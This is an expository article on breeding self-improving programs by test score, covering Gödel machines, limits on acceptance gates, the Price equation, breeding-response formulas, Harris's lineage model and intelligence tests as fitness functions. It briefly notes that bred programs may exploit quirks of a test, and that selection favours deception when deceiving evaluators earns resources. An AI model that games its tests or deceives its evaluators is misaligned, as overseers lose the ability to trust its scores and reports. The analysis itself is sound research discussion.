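# Intelligence tests as fitness functions for self-improving programs

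## Breeding self-improving programs by test score

A seed AI is a computer program built to improve itself, or to write improved versions of itself, over many rounds. LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and artificial intelligence, credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The site describes a program that starts with very little intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by rewriting its own source code without human help. The idea is older than the term. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers write the equivalent of a child's mind and then educate it. He also cites I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

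Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for programs that get better at improving themselves. Many programs improve without doing that. For example, a program that optimises other programs for speed may become 20% faster when run on its own code. Another pass may gain 3%, and after a few more the gains stop, presumably because each faster version still applies the same optimisations as the last.

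One way to run a seed AI is to breed it. A program writes new programs, a test scores them, the best scorers write the next batch, and the cycle repeats. A program that writes or modifies another is a *parent*, the program it produces is its *child*, and all later programs in the line are *descendants*. The *fitness function* is the rule that turns a program's measured behaviour into its chance of becoming a parent. In the simplest case, only the top scorer becomes a parent.

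Programmers have used genetic programming to breed programs for decades, but they write a fixed procedure, usually random mutation and recombination, that produces the children of every program. A seed AI writes its own successors, so its *test score*, meaning its own result on the test, may be a poor guide to its *improving ability*, meaning its capacity to produce successors better than itself. The experimenter can do little about this directly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people control the fitness function by deciding which programs get to run, but do not control which descendants a given program proposes.

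Today's examples are mostly coding agents, which are language models that read, write and run code. The model usually stays fixed, and the agent edits its *harness*, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys several such agents. The test is usually a *coding benchmark*, a set of programming tasks with automatic checks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used two, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. In both, the agent gets a code repository and has to change the code as instructed.

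### Proof or test

Any self-modifying program needs a rule for accepting changes, and the strictest such rule requires proof that a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that contains, besides the code for dealing with its environment, a searcher that tests pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. The program adopts a rewrite only once the searcher has proved that switching to it gives higher expected utility than keeping the current program. Keeping the current program includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite. Because the utility covers the machine's whole remaining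 life, the proof also accounts for the later self-modifications that the rewrite makes possible, and so covers both how well the new program performs and how good a parent it is for later versions.

Such a proof is hard to get, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove, whether for lack of axioms or lack of time. Zhang and colleagues go further and call such proofs "impossible in practice" for most changes to an AI system. For example, giving a coding agent an extra tool for running tests may seem like an obvious gain, but a tool tuned to one setup can confuse an agent in another, and the effect depends on how the underlying model was trained. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal reasoning can handle chance and uncertainty well enough, but that it is hard to obtain a model of a complex learning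 system from which a proof could start.

So in practice, self-improving systems have relied on tests. Schmidhuber's own earlier working systems measured how fast they were gaining reward, and from time to time they undid self-modifications after which that rate had not increased. The more recent systems named after the Gödel machine still rewrite themselves, but they replace the search for proofs with a search over observed utility, as *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes it.

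Schmidhuber's objection to testing still stands. If what matters is a program's behaviour over a whole lifetime of learning, then a complete test takes a whole lifetime, and the experimenter can test only one program. Any test short enough to use covers only a sample of that behaviour.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a more formal limit. It defines a "gate" as any procedure that takes a current program and a proposed replacement as input and always halts with a verdict of accept or reject. No gate can accept all true improvements and nothing else. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the gate on itself, behaves badly if the verdict is "accept" and behaves well if it is "reject", so either verdict would be wrong. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own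 code in this way.) The result also holds for gates that make random choices, as long as their chance of error must stay below one in three.

The guarantee returns if the gate limits how long it runs each candidate and how many candidates it tests, but it then holds only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the time-limited score and lowers the true one. These are worst cases, with programs built to defeat the gate, and they don't estimate how often an ordinary test goes wrong on ordinary candidates. Safety alone is still possible, since a gate that rejects every candidate never accepts a bad one, but no gate can reject every bad candidate and also accept every true improvement.

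Wu and colleagues propose a standard of evidence between a proof and a bare score. The experimenter compares the candidate with the current program on fresh test items and adopts it only if the statistical evidence is strong enough. Each comparison gets a share of a fixed error budget δ. For instance, the k-th comparison may have a false-acceptance probability of at most δ/[k(k+1)], so that the shares sum to δ over an unlimited number of comparisons. If the sampling assumptions hold, the probability of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. This guards against lucky scores, but it does not establish how good the candidate will be at producing later programs, because the guarantee covers only the score on one declared objective. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not compare the whole future that follows from adopting the change with the future that follows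 from refusing it.

### The Challenger and the Master

An early, informal statement of what a score would have to predict comes from a blog called Seed AI, whose author was trying to build such a program in 2007. In the same week of September, the journal *Minds and Machines* published *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) online. The paper reviewed fifty years of failed attempts. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a predefined area. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, had worked well for a while and then "run out of steam". Genetic programming had stalled in the same way. Sceptics called the belief that a machine could improve itself without limit the bootstrap fallacy. Hall granted that the experiments so far supported the sceptics, but he did not think they settled the matter, since the scientific community as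 a whole seems to go on learning without any visible limit.

The blog proposed starting with a generator that produces random output and measuring its intelligence. The process then treats the output as new programs, measures each one, and reports the scores back to the generator. Whenever a new program beats the highest score so far, it becomes the generator. The author thought that a more intelligent program would be harder to improve but also better at making improvements, and conceded that nobody knew whether the difficulty or the ability would grow faster.

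Breeding self-improving programs by test score requires a quick measure of intelligence. *12:50, press Return* (2007) describes a first version that its author and a friend named Nils made in an evening. Their "IQ-function" scored how well a program could generate other programs, which the post calls leaves, when its only help was feedback on how close each leaf came to what the experimenters wanted. The test therefore already resembled the job it was meant to select programs for.

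They also tested whether a high-scoring program could produce other high scorers. A program that set a new record became a *Challenger* and could write program generators of its own. If one of these set a new record in turn, the Challenger was promoted to *Master*, and that generator became the next Challenger.

The programs ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own instruction set, in which every sequence of integers is a valid program and no instruction can cause an error. This matters because the first parent writes at random. On an ordinary processor, most random bytes are meaningless and trigger errors that take time to handle, so the authors judged that their simulated machine, though slower, would finish the work sooner.

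By their account, the random seed immediately began to find programs that scored higher than it did. After 15 seconds, by Nils's estimate, a Challenger became a Master. After a longer time, this Master produced a Challenger that became what the post calls the third-generation Master.

These results are hard to interpret because the post reports no scores, no count of the programs tried, no repeated runs and, most importantly, no control. The first Challengers came from a random generator, so luck alone could produce a record scorer, at least while the record was low. To find out whether a Challenger was better than the seed at generating programs, the experimenters would have had to let the seed keep generating for the same length of time and compare the two, and nothing in the post suggests that they did. They also hadn't looked inside the winners; a way to inspect the generated programs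 was still on their list of things to build, along with a better IQ test. The post doesn't give enough evidence to tell whether the bred programs became better programmers or found some quirk of the IQ-function. Its selection rule is unusual because it takes a program's child into account before giving the program its full rank.

### What the score has to predict

From this work the author drew two demands on a fitness function.

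The test must be fast. On one machine, a test that takes a second can score 3,600 programs in an hour, while a test that takes an hour can score only one. But the goal was to measure something like the long-run growth rate of a program's performance, and a fast test measures only the very beginning of a run in which performance has to stay good for many thousand times longer. Someone who has already decided to use tests therefore still faces Schmidhuber's objection.

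The author's other demand was that a program's score on a good test correlate highly with its ability to generate programs that do even better. The author called this a necessary condition, thought it might be sufficient, and suggested that tests themselves could compete on it. Nobody had shown any of this, and the blog presents it only as an idea.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to +1. To calculate it, we multiply each program's distance from the average score by its distance from the average of the other quantity, counting distances below average as negative. We then average these products over all programs and divide by the standard deviations of both quantities, which measure how widely each spreads around its average. A result of +1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that the straight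 line that best fits the data is flat, so the expected value of the other quantity along that line is the same at every score.

Arguments for an intelligence explosion tend to assume a high correlation. Yampolskiy describes the philosopher David Chalmers's version, in which each system designs a slightly more capable one until the series reaches superintelligence. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Zhang and colleagues list the corresponding claim about coding benchmarks as a "key assumption" of their system. A breeder of programs needs to measure the correlation, and the result depends on what goes into the second column.

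Suppose four programs score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their best children beat them by 3, 1, 4 and 2 points. The correlation between a program's score and its gain is zero, and the top scorer's gain of 2 is below the average of 2.5. Yet the children score 13, 21, 34 and 42, so the correlation between parents' and children's scores is 0.995. The author's stricter wording, under which a child counts only if it sets a new record, does not help either. Only the child with 42 beats the old record of 40, so the program that scored 40 becomes a Master and the program that scored 30 does not, although its gain was twice as large.

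## What selection on a score passes to later generations

When a breeder picks parent programs by score, the next generation differs from the last because the parents differ from the average program and because the children differ from their parents. Biologists separate these two effects with an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. It assumes nothing about how parents produce children, so it holds for programs that write their own successors as well as for animals.

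### The Price equation

Take a population of programs and any trait z that has a number, such as the test score or improving ability. Divide each program's number of children by the average number, and call the result its relative fitness v. A program with v = 2 has twice as many children as the average program, and v averages 1 over the population. Write z′ for the average trait among a program's children. A parent with more children counts for more in the next generation, so the new mean is the average of v·z′ over all parents:

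change in mean z = average(v·z′) − average(z)

Adding and subtracting average(v·z) gives

change in mean z = [average(v·z) − average(z)] + average(v·(z′ − z))

Since v averages 1, the bracket is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. That is the covariance of v and z, which is their correlation before the division by the two standard deviations. The result is the Price equation:

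change in mean z = Cov(v, z) + average(v·(z′ − z))

The covariance is the selection term. The other term, often called the transmission term, is the average change from parent to child, weighted by family size. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that it includes everything except selection, even lightning strikes and new sources of food. In a seed AI, it also includes the parents' design work.

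The four programs in the earlier example score 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their children score 3, 1, 4 and 2 points higher than they do. If the breeder gives each program children in proportion to its score, v is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and the mean score rises from 25 to 32.5. Of these 7.5 points, 5 come from selection and 2.5 from the changes that parents made to their children.

The trait can also be the gain itself, as a one-generation measure of improving ability. Its covariance with v is zero, so the selected parents improve their children by 2.5 points on average, the same as randomly chosen parents would. Selection therefore raises scores without making the programs better at improving their children.

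So if the number of children does not covary with improving ability, the selection term for that trait is zero. Improving ability may still change, because children may turn out to be better or worse improvers than their parents, but the breeder doesn't control that. There is one complication, which is that v also appears in the transmission term. Frank gives another version of the equation that avoids this. Adding and subtracting average(z′), instead of average(v·z), leads to

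change in mean z = Cov(v, z′) + average(z′ − z)

The second average no longer involves v. It is the change that would occur if every program had the same number of children. Selection adds to improving ability only through the covariance between a program's fitness and its children's improving ability.

This version has a practical drawback because the plain average covers all programs, including those that never become parents. A breeder can calculate it only by letting some low scorers write children too. In Frank's example, very sick animals would pass on a trait badly but never breed, so they affect the plain average but not the next generation.

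The selection term for the gain depends on how the gain covaries with fitness, and fitness need not be proportional to the score. In the example, score and gain are uncorrelated, yet the selection term is +0.5 if only the two top scorers become parents and −0.5 if only the top scorer does. These differences arise by chance because there are only four programs, but a breeder who picks a single parent is exposed to such chance effects in every round.

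Some biologists think the Price equation is empty. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology and say that people mistake it for a model. He agrees that it is a tautology, as he had said years earlier, but he still thinks the separation it makes is useful. Both sides have a point for someone breeding programs, because the equation shows which covariance matters but the breeder has to measure its value.

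A covariance between a trait and fitness does not show what causes it. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the trait may raise fitness, fitness may raise the trait, or some third factor may raise both. For example, if some programs ran with more computing time than others, they might both score higher and write better children. The correlation would then shrink or vanish if every program had the same computing time.

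### How much a correlation is worth

Plant and animal breeders turn the covariance into a forecast. Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama (2023), in *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter on plant breeding, start from the selection differential S, which is the average of the selected group minus the average of the whole population. Dividing S by the standard deviation gives the intensity of selection, i. The response in the offspring is R = b·S, where b is the slope of the line that predicts offspring from parents. (Plants and animals usually have two parents, so the chapter uses the average of both. A program usually has one.)

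The same reasoning works for any target that a breeder wants to raise by selecting on a score. If r is the correlation between score and target, the slope is r times the target's standard deviation divided by the score's standard deviation. The selected programs lie i standard deviations above the average score. Multiplying the two, the score's standard deviation cancels, and

expected gain = intensity × correlation × spread of the target

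where "spread" means the standard deviation. Suppose the target is the average score of a program's descendants, with a spread of 5 points, and the breeder keeps the top 20% of programs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the intensity is 1.4. The selected programs' descendants then beat the average by 2.1 points at a correlation of 0.3, by 5.6 points at 0.8 and by 7.0 points at a perfect correlation of 1.

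A breeder with a weak test can try to make up for it by being more selective. At a correlation of 0.3, reaching 5.6 points takes a selection intensity of about 3.7, which means keeping the best program out of about 4,000 instead of one in five, and so producing about 800 times as many programs per parent. A very fast test might make that practical if producing the programs also takes little compute, but the calculation assumes that the relationship between score and target stays linear at extreme scores.

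Variation in programs' ability to improve their children matters as much as the correlation between that ability and the test score. If all programs in a population are about equally good at improving their children, selecting with even a perfect test of this ability gains almost nothing.

Another way to read a correlation is to draw two programs at random and ask how often the one with the higher score also has the better descendants. If score and target follow a joint normal distribution, the probability is

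1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. This is about 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and 80% at 0.8, against 50% for a coin toss. The formula has a simple geometric origin. After rescaling, the difference in score and the difference in target behave like the shadows of one randomly pointing arrow on two lines, and the cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The shadows have opposite signs only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. The narrower the angle, the more often the two differences agree.

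These formulas describe averages, but a breeder who keeps only the best children cares about the exceptional ones. Suppose one program's children all score 50, while another's average 45 but one in ten reaches 70. A breeder who produces a hundred children and keeps the best should prefer the second program. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, makes a related point about genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by mutation and recombination. He gives counterexamples to the correlation statistic commonly used to predict how well such a search will do. He recommends instead estimating how the fitness of offspring depends on the fitness of their parents, which he calls the transmission function in the fitness domain.

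The Price equation itself can handle exceptional offspring, because z can be any measurement. If z is 1 for a program that beats the old record and 0 for any other, the mean of z is the share of record-breakers, and Cov(v, z′) shows whether the breeder has favoured the programs that produce them.

### Inherited level and improving ability

A high score can go with good descendants for two quite different reasons. Children may start from what their parent had already achieved, which is the *inherited level*, or the parent may be good at making improvements. The covariance in Frank's second version of the Price equation separates them. A child's score is its parent's score plus the gain, so when z is the test score,

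Cov(v, z′) = Cov(v, z) + Cov(v, z′ − z)

Here Cov(v, z) measures how strongly selection favours programs that are already good, and Cov(v, z′ − z) measures how strongly it favours programs that improve their children more. In the example with four programs, the first term contributes 5 points and the second contributes nothing.

Inherited level alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose all four programs improve their children by exactly 3 points. The children score 13, 23, 33 and 43, and the correlation between parents' and children's scores is 1, even though no program is a better improver than any other. If the breeder keeps only the program that scored 40, selection produces a one-time gain of 15 points over the average, and ten generations later that lead is still 15 points.

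Differences in programs' ability to improve themselves accumulate over generations. Suppose one line starts with a program that scores 10 and gains 5 points per generation, while another starts at 40 and gains 3. The first line catches up after fifteen generations and leads from then on. Whether the head start or the rate matters more therefore depends on how long the search runs. In a search of ten generations, the breeder should pick the program that scores 40.

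In today's self-modifying coding agents, a child's benchmark score probably depends mostly on the performance level it inherits, since a child typically begins as its parent's harness with some edits. A strong correlation between parents' and children's scores would therefore be unsurprising, and it would be little evidence of which parents make the best edits.

Chance in the test reduces how much of a parent's score advantage its offspring inherit. Frank follows the usual practice in genetics and splits a parent's trait into a part that passes to the offspring and a part that does not. For a program, the part that does not pass on includes luck in which tasks the test drew and in what the language model produced. Heritability, h², is the share of the variance that passes on. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, h² is 0.5. Parents chosen for scores 10 points above average will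 then have offspring that score, on average, 5 points above it before any improvement.

Luck also distorts the obvious measure of improving ability, the child's score minus the parent's. A parent with a lucky score looks like a bad improver because its child doesn't inherit the luck. If all programs improve equally well and half the variance in scores is luck, the measured gain falls by half a point for every extra point of parental score. A breeder who looks only at measured gains will therefore tend to underrate high scorers as improvers, although looking only at children's scores tends to overrate them. The breeder can remove the underrating by testing the parent again and subtracting the new score instead, because the luck in the new score is independent of the luck that got the parent chosen.

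More testing raises heritability, and raises it more when the extra runs are on different tasks. In the formula that Beavis and colleagues give for field trials, the variance from varieties doing well in some places and badly in others shrinks only with the number of places, while ordinary error shrinks with the total number of plots. For programs, coding tasks correspond to places and runs to plots. If lasting differences between programs have a variance of 10, differences peculiar to one task 10, and random error 20, one run on one task gives a heritability of 0.25. Four runs on the same task raise it to 0.40, and one run on each of four tasks raises it to 0.57. But repeating a test of a program's present level does not make it a test of the program's ability to make improvements.

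### How the correlation can build up

The Price equation covers a single step. As Frank explains, applying it again requires knowing which of the new programs have children and what those children are like, and the equation doesn't contain this information. This matters because a score that doesn't predict the ability to make improvements now may predict it later.

Suppose the four programs' lines keep their gains of 3, 1, 4 and 2 points per generation, and the breeder lets all four continue. At the start, the correlation between score and gain is zero. After ten generations, the lines score 40, 30, 70 and 60, and the correlation is 0.71. After twenty, it is 0.89. By then a line's score consists mostly of its accumulated gains, so the score is a fair measure of how well the line improves itself.

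Selection on a score favors good improvers only if they survive long enough. If the top scorer's line gains 2 points per generation and another line gains 4, the second line would draw level after five generations, but a breeder who keeps only the top scorer in the first round will already have discarded it. Children must also inherit their parents' ability to make improvements, which isn't guaranteed when a program rewrites the code it uses to make them.

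In *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (1994), Altenberg described a version of this effect in ordinary genetic programming. He defined evolvability as a population's capacity to generate new members that exceed the highest fitness reached so far, which is close to the requirement for programs later described on the Seed AI blog. He predicted that some blocks of code will spread because they are more likely than others to raise a program's fitness when added to it. The population would then become better at producing improvements, although nobody had selected for that. He also used Price's theorem to show that this requires mutation and recombination to produce offspring whose fitness correlates with their parents' fitness.

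*A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) argues that only a long-term analysis can fully show how a population evolves. It centers on the Lyapunov exponent, a long-run growth rate that does not appear in the covariance equations. A theory of self-improving programs needs a similar long-run measure.

### Lines of descent on a one-way tree

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by Kenneth Harris of University College London, starts from the standard biological model, in which mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. Even in this model, the type with the highest fitness does not always win. If its fitness peak is narrow, most of its offspring mutate off the peak and are much less fit, while the offspring of a type on a lower, broader peak mostly stay on it. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one peak is as wide as a typical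 mutation is large, and another is half as high but ten times as wide. Harris's formula gives the high peak a long-run growth rate of 0.76 and the low one 0.90. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses support it.

Programs that design their successors may change almost completely in one generation and are unlikely to ever return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with an infinite tree. Each program is a node, and the branches below it are the successors it might propose, each with a fixed probability. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources people allocate to its descendants. In each generation, the model multiplies the amount of every program by its fitness and divides the result among its proposed successors.

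Fitness need not rise in this model. The simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program proposes exactly one successor. People then have nothing to choose between, and fitness can change in any way, including falling towards zero. Because no generation has any variation, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and the whole change comes from differences between parent and child. Harris grants that it seems odd for a program to design worse successors, but adds that a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards later success.

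He defines the *lineage exponent* to describe long-run success. If the process starts with one unit of a program and runs for s generations, the s-th root of the total of all its descendants is the average growth factor per generation. The lineage exponent is the limit of this factor as s grows. Equivalently, it is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the mean fitness of the program's descendants in each generation.

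Two lines without branches show how far this can differ from early results. Line A grows by a factor of 1.2 in every generation. Line B does not grow for three generations, then grows by a factor of 1.5 in each generation after that.

| Generation | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 3.38 |

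Line B leads from the sixth generation, and by the twentieth it makes up 96% of the total. From the start, its lineage exponent is 1.5 and line A's is 1.2. In Harris's process, line B survives its slow start because resources shrink or grow in proportion and never drop to zero. A breeder who kept only the larger line at any point in the first five generations would have lost line B.

Harris proves that if one group of programs has a higher exponent than all the rest, its share of the population approaches 100%. But some lines have no single exponent. If fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks that lengthen fast enough, each new block outweighs all the earlier ones, so the average growth factor keeps rising and falling without settling. For such lines he uses an upper and a lower exponent, which mark the range the average moves within in the long run.

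A descendant's lineage exponent also cannot exceed its ancestor's. Suppose one unit of program n produces an amount c of program m after k generations. All of m's descendants are also n's descendants, so n's line after k + t generations is at least c times as large as m's line after t. The t-th root of c approaches 1 as t grows, so this constant factor does not affect the long-run growth rate, and n's exponent is at least as high as m's.

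A child can still have higher fitness than its parent and be better at designing successors, so this does not prove that self-improvement is impossible. The parent's exponent already counts whatever its most successful branch will achieve, including discoveries many generations ahead. A child either keeps that potential or loses some of it, so a breeder cannot choose parents that lift the long-run growth rate above what the first program's tree contains. When all exponents exist, the branches that have lost some of the first program's potential may do well for a while, but their share of the population eventually goes to zero.

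### Keeping a copy

Harris looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. The first, η-preservation, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a child at least as fit as itself. A breeder could arrange this by having each program propose itself as one of its successors. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η·f*, where f* is the highest fitness that the tree can reach or approach. This bound is weak if η is small, and mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

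A stronger condition, η-locking, requires each program to produce, with probability at least η, a locked copy of itself. The locked copy has the same fitness and only ever makes further copies. Harris proves that under this condition, if reachable fitness has a finite upper limit f*, mean fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

The proof compares growth rates, using any level a slightly below f*. Some program in the tree has a fitness above a, and its locked copies multiply at that rate forever. Programs outside this locked, high-fitness group grow more slowly. Those with fitness of at most a grow at a rate of at most a. Those with higher fitness lose a share η of their offspring to the locked group in every generation, which keeps their growth below a if a is close enough to f*. The locked group therefore takes over, and the argument works for every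 a below f*.

Locking prevents the population from losing a good program because its children are bad, but it doesn't make any program a better designer. The upper limit on fitness is essential. Without it, programs far fitter than any before them can keep appearing, and if most of their children are useless, those children can repeatedly fill almost a fraction 1 − η of the population.

The convergence result also has practical limits. The model tracks shares of a population, so a successor with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing still gets a proportionate share, which then grows. A real search that tests a few hundred programs would almost certainly never find it. The theorem also leaves open how many generations convergence takes. Harris lists other simplifications: programs in the model don't communicate, can't merge code from separate lines, and don't adjust their designs to what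 other programs or people do.

"Fitness" here means allocated resources. Harris leaves open how people allocate them. They may go by programs' performance on tasks or by their own judgment, for instance after talking to the programs or testing their descendants. If a coding benchmark sets the allocation, fitness automatically has an upper limit, because no program can solve more than 100% of the tasks, and the theorem then guarantees the highest reachable benchmark score. If deceiving the evaluators earns resources, selection also favours deception.

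Harris also considers programs' usefulness to people, which he allows to differ from fitness. If average usefulness varies continuously with fitness, then under η-locking and bounded fitness it converges to the average usefulness of programs at f*. The same result applies to any quantity that depends on fitness in this way, but the ability to improve is an awkward case because, under the same conditions, locked copies take over the population, and a locked copy produces only itself. That is enough for a breeder who wants one excellent program, but continuing the process requires keeping some unlocked programs running and choosing among them, without knowing from a high score which will write better successors.

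## Which test, and why its score might carry over to program design

A breeder who selects programs by score gets more of whatever the test measures. The test can measure general intelligence, on the assumption that an intelligent program will also be good at designing programs, or a narrower skill as close as possible to program design.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that anyone who wants to build more intelligent systems needs a feedback signal, which requires a definition of intelligence and a way to compare systems with each other and with people. Yampolskiy suggests that IQ tests adapted to machines could approximate such a measure for self-improving programs. But he also lists what Chalmers called the *correlation obstacle*, the possibility that none of the properties we would like to amplify correlates with the ability to design better software.

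Psychologists check an intelligence test against something outside the test. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of Alfred Binet's 1905 test. It consisted of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and it predicted how well children did at school. It is less clear what a test for animals should predict. If the answer were the number of offspring, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. For a self-improving program, the obvious thing to predict is the quality of its descendants, but the general tests described below were not checked against this by their designers.

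### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from the idea that an agent is intelligent if it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their setup, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, then sees the coins and gets a reward if it was right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think nearly any game, puzzle or test fits this format.

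An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
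- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the *reference machine*, the general-purpose computer for which the program is written.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The set E contains environments that reward an agent for writing good programs, as long as those environments limit the programs' running time. But such environments are complex, so they get very little weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, and only the third required writing programs. Agent A earns 0.8, 0.8 and 0 in them, and agent B earns 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Agent A's universal intelligence is 0.30 and agent B's is 0.25, although B writes perfect programs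 and A writes none. A realistic programming task would take far more than ten bits to describe, so its weight would be much smaller. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This program would itself be a description of that string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that produces a string gives an upper limit for K, but proving that no shorter program would do requires knowing what every shorter program eventually prints, and no general procedure can determine which of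 them ever stop.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted to define intelligence and leave testing for later. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, who have worked on intelligence tests, also point out that a definition of intelligence does not necessarily give anyone a way to evaluate it.

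### Algorithmic IQ

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the formula into a practical test called Algorithmic IQ, which samples environments instead of summing over all of them. A computer writes random symbols until they form a complete program, which becomes an environment. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments come up more often. The test can therefore average the agent's reward over the sample without calculating K.

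The programs are written in BF, a language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness chose it because random BF code is always valid. Random code was also valid on the virtual machine of the 2007 breeding experiment, but there the random programs were being tested, whereas here they make up the test. In every cycle, the computer puts the agent's action on the program's input tape and runs the program. The program's first output symbol is the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next is the observation. Programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a cycle are removed from the sample. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of its rewards is flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

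Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest acts at random, and the most advanced, MC-AIXI, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

They also describe how any breeder can decide whether a child is better than its parent by testing both on the same sample of environments. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If each score has a variance of 4, testing the programs on separate samples gives the difference a variance of 8. If they are tested on the same sample and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 3.6 and the variance of the difference is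 0.8. The breeder then needs a tenth as many environments for the same precision.

What Algorithmic IQ measures depends on the reference machine. If it resembled the programming language Lisp, which is built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists would come up more often, and agents would gain most from getting better at those. Legg and Veness think a complex reference machine should ideally resemble the real world, but such a machine is hard to develop. With BF as the reference machine, almost 40% of the environments come from programs of ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols did nothing very interesting, and they could not understand many programs of about thirty symbols.

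None of the six agents designs programs. Their ranking shows that the score orders learning algorithms sensibly, but not whether a bred program with a higher Algorithmic IQ would write better successors. A breeder could look for a reference machine that makes program-writing environments common, but that would be close to testing program design directly.

### Graded sequence problems

Another way to make a general test is to ask for the next symbol in a sequence. Such questions rely on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and 58 for k = 5.

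In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test, which defines "simplest" precisely. Short programs for a tiny machine with three registers generate the sequences, and the designers grade each sequence by its complexity. Grading takes a lot of computation because it involves searching through possible programs. According to Legg and Veness, calculating the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. But the designers only have to do this once for each question. After that, the test takes little computation, and a breeder can move on to harder grades as the programs improve.

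Legg and Veness do not consider the C-test a complete test of intelligence, because a subject who can only watch a sequence has no chance to explore. That matters for self-improvement, since a program that modifies itself has to try things and learn from the results.

Hernández-Orallo and other colleagues later built an interactive test with environments of three, six or nine states. They gave it to people and to a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward each action tends to bring in each state. The people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. A test with this result is a poor way for a breeder to find program designers, because it doesn't score people, who can write programs, above a Q-learning table, which can't.

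### What an automatic test needs

A test that has to score thousands of programs must run without human judges. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, describes such a test as two programs. A *problem generator* uses random bits to produce each problem, along with secret data that the program under test never sees. A *solution checker* scores the answer using the problem and the secret data. The program under test may submit any number of answers to each problem, but only the last one counts. Its result is its total score after a given time, so both quality and speed matter.

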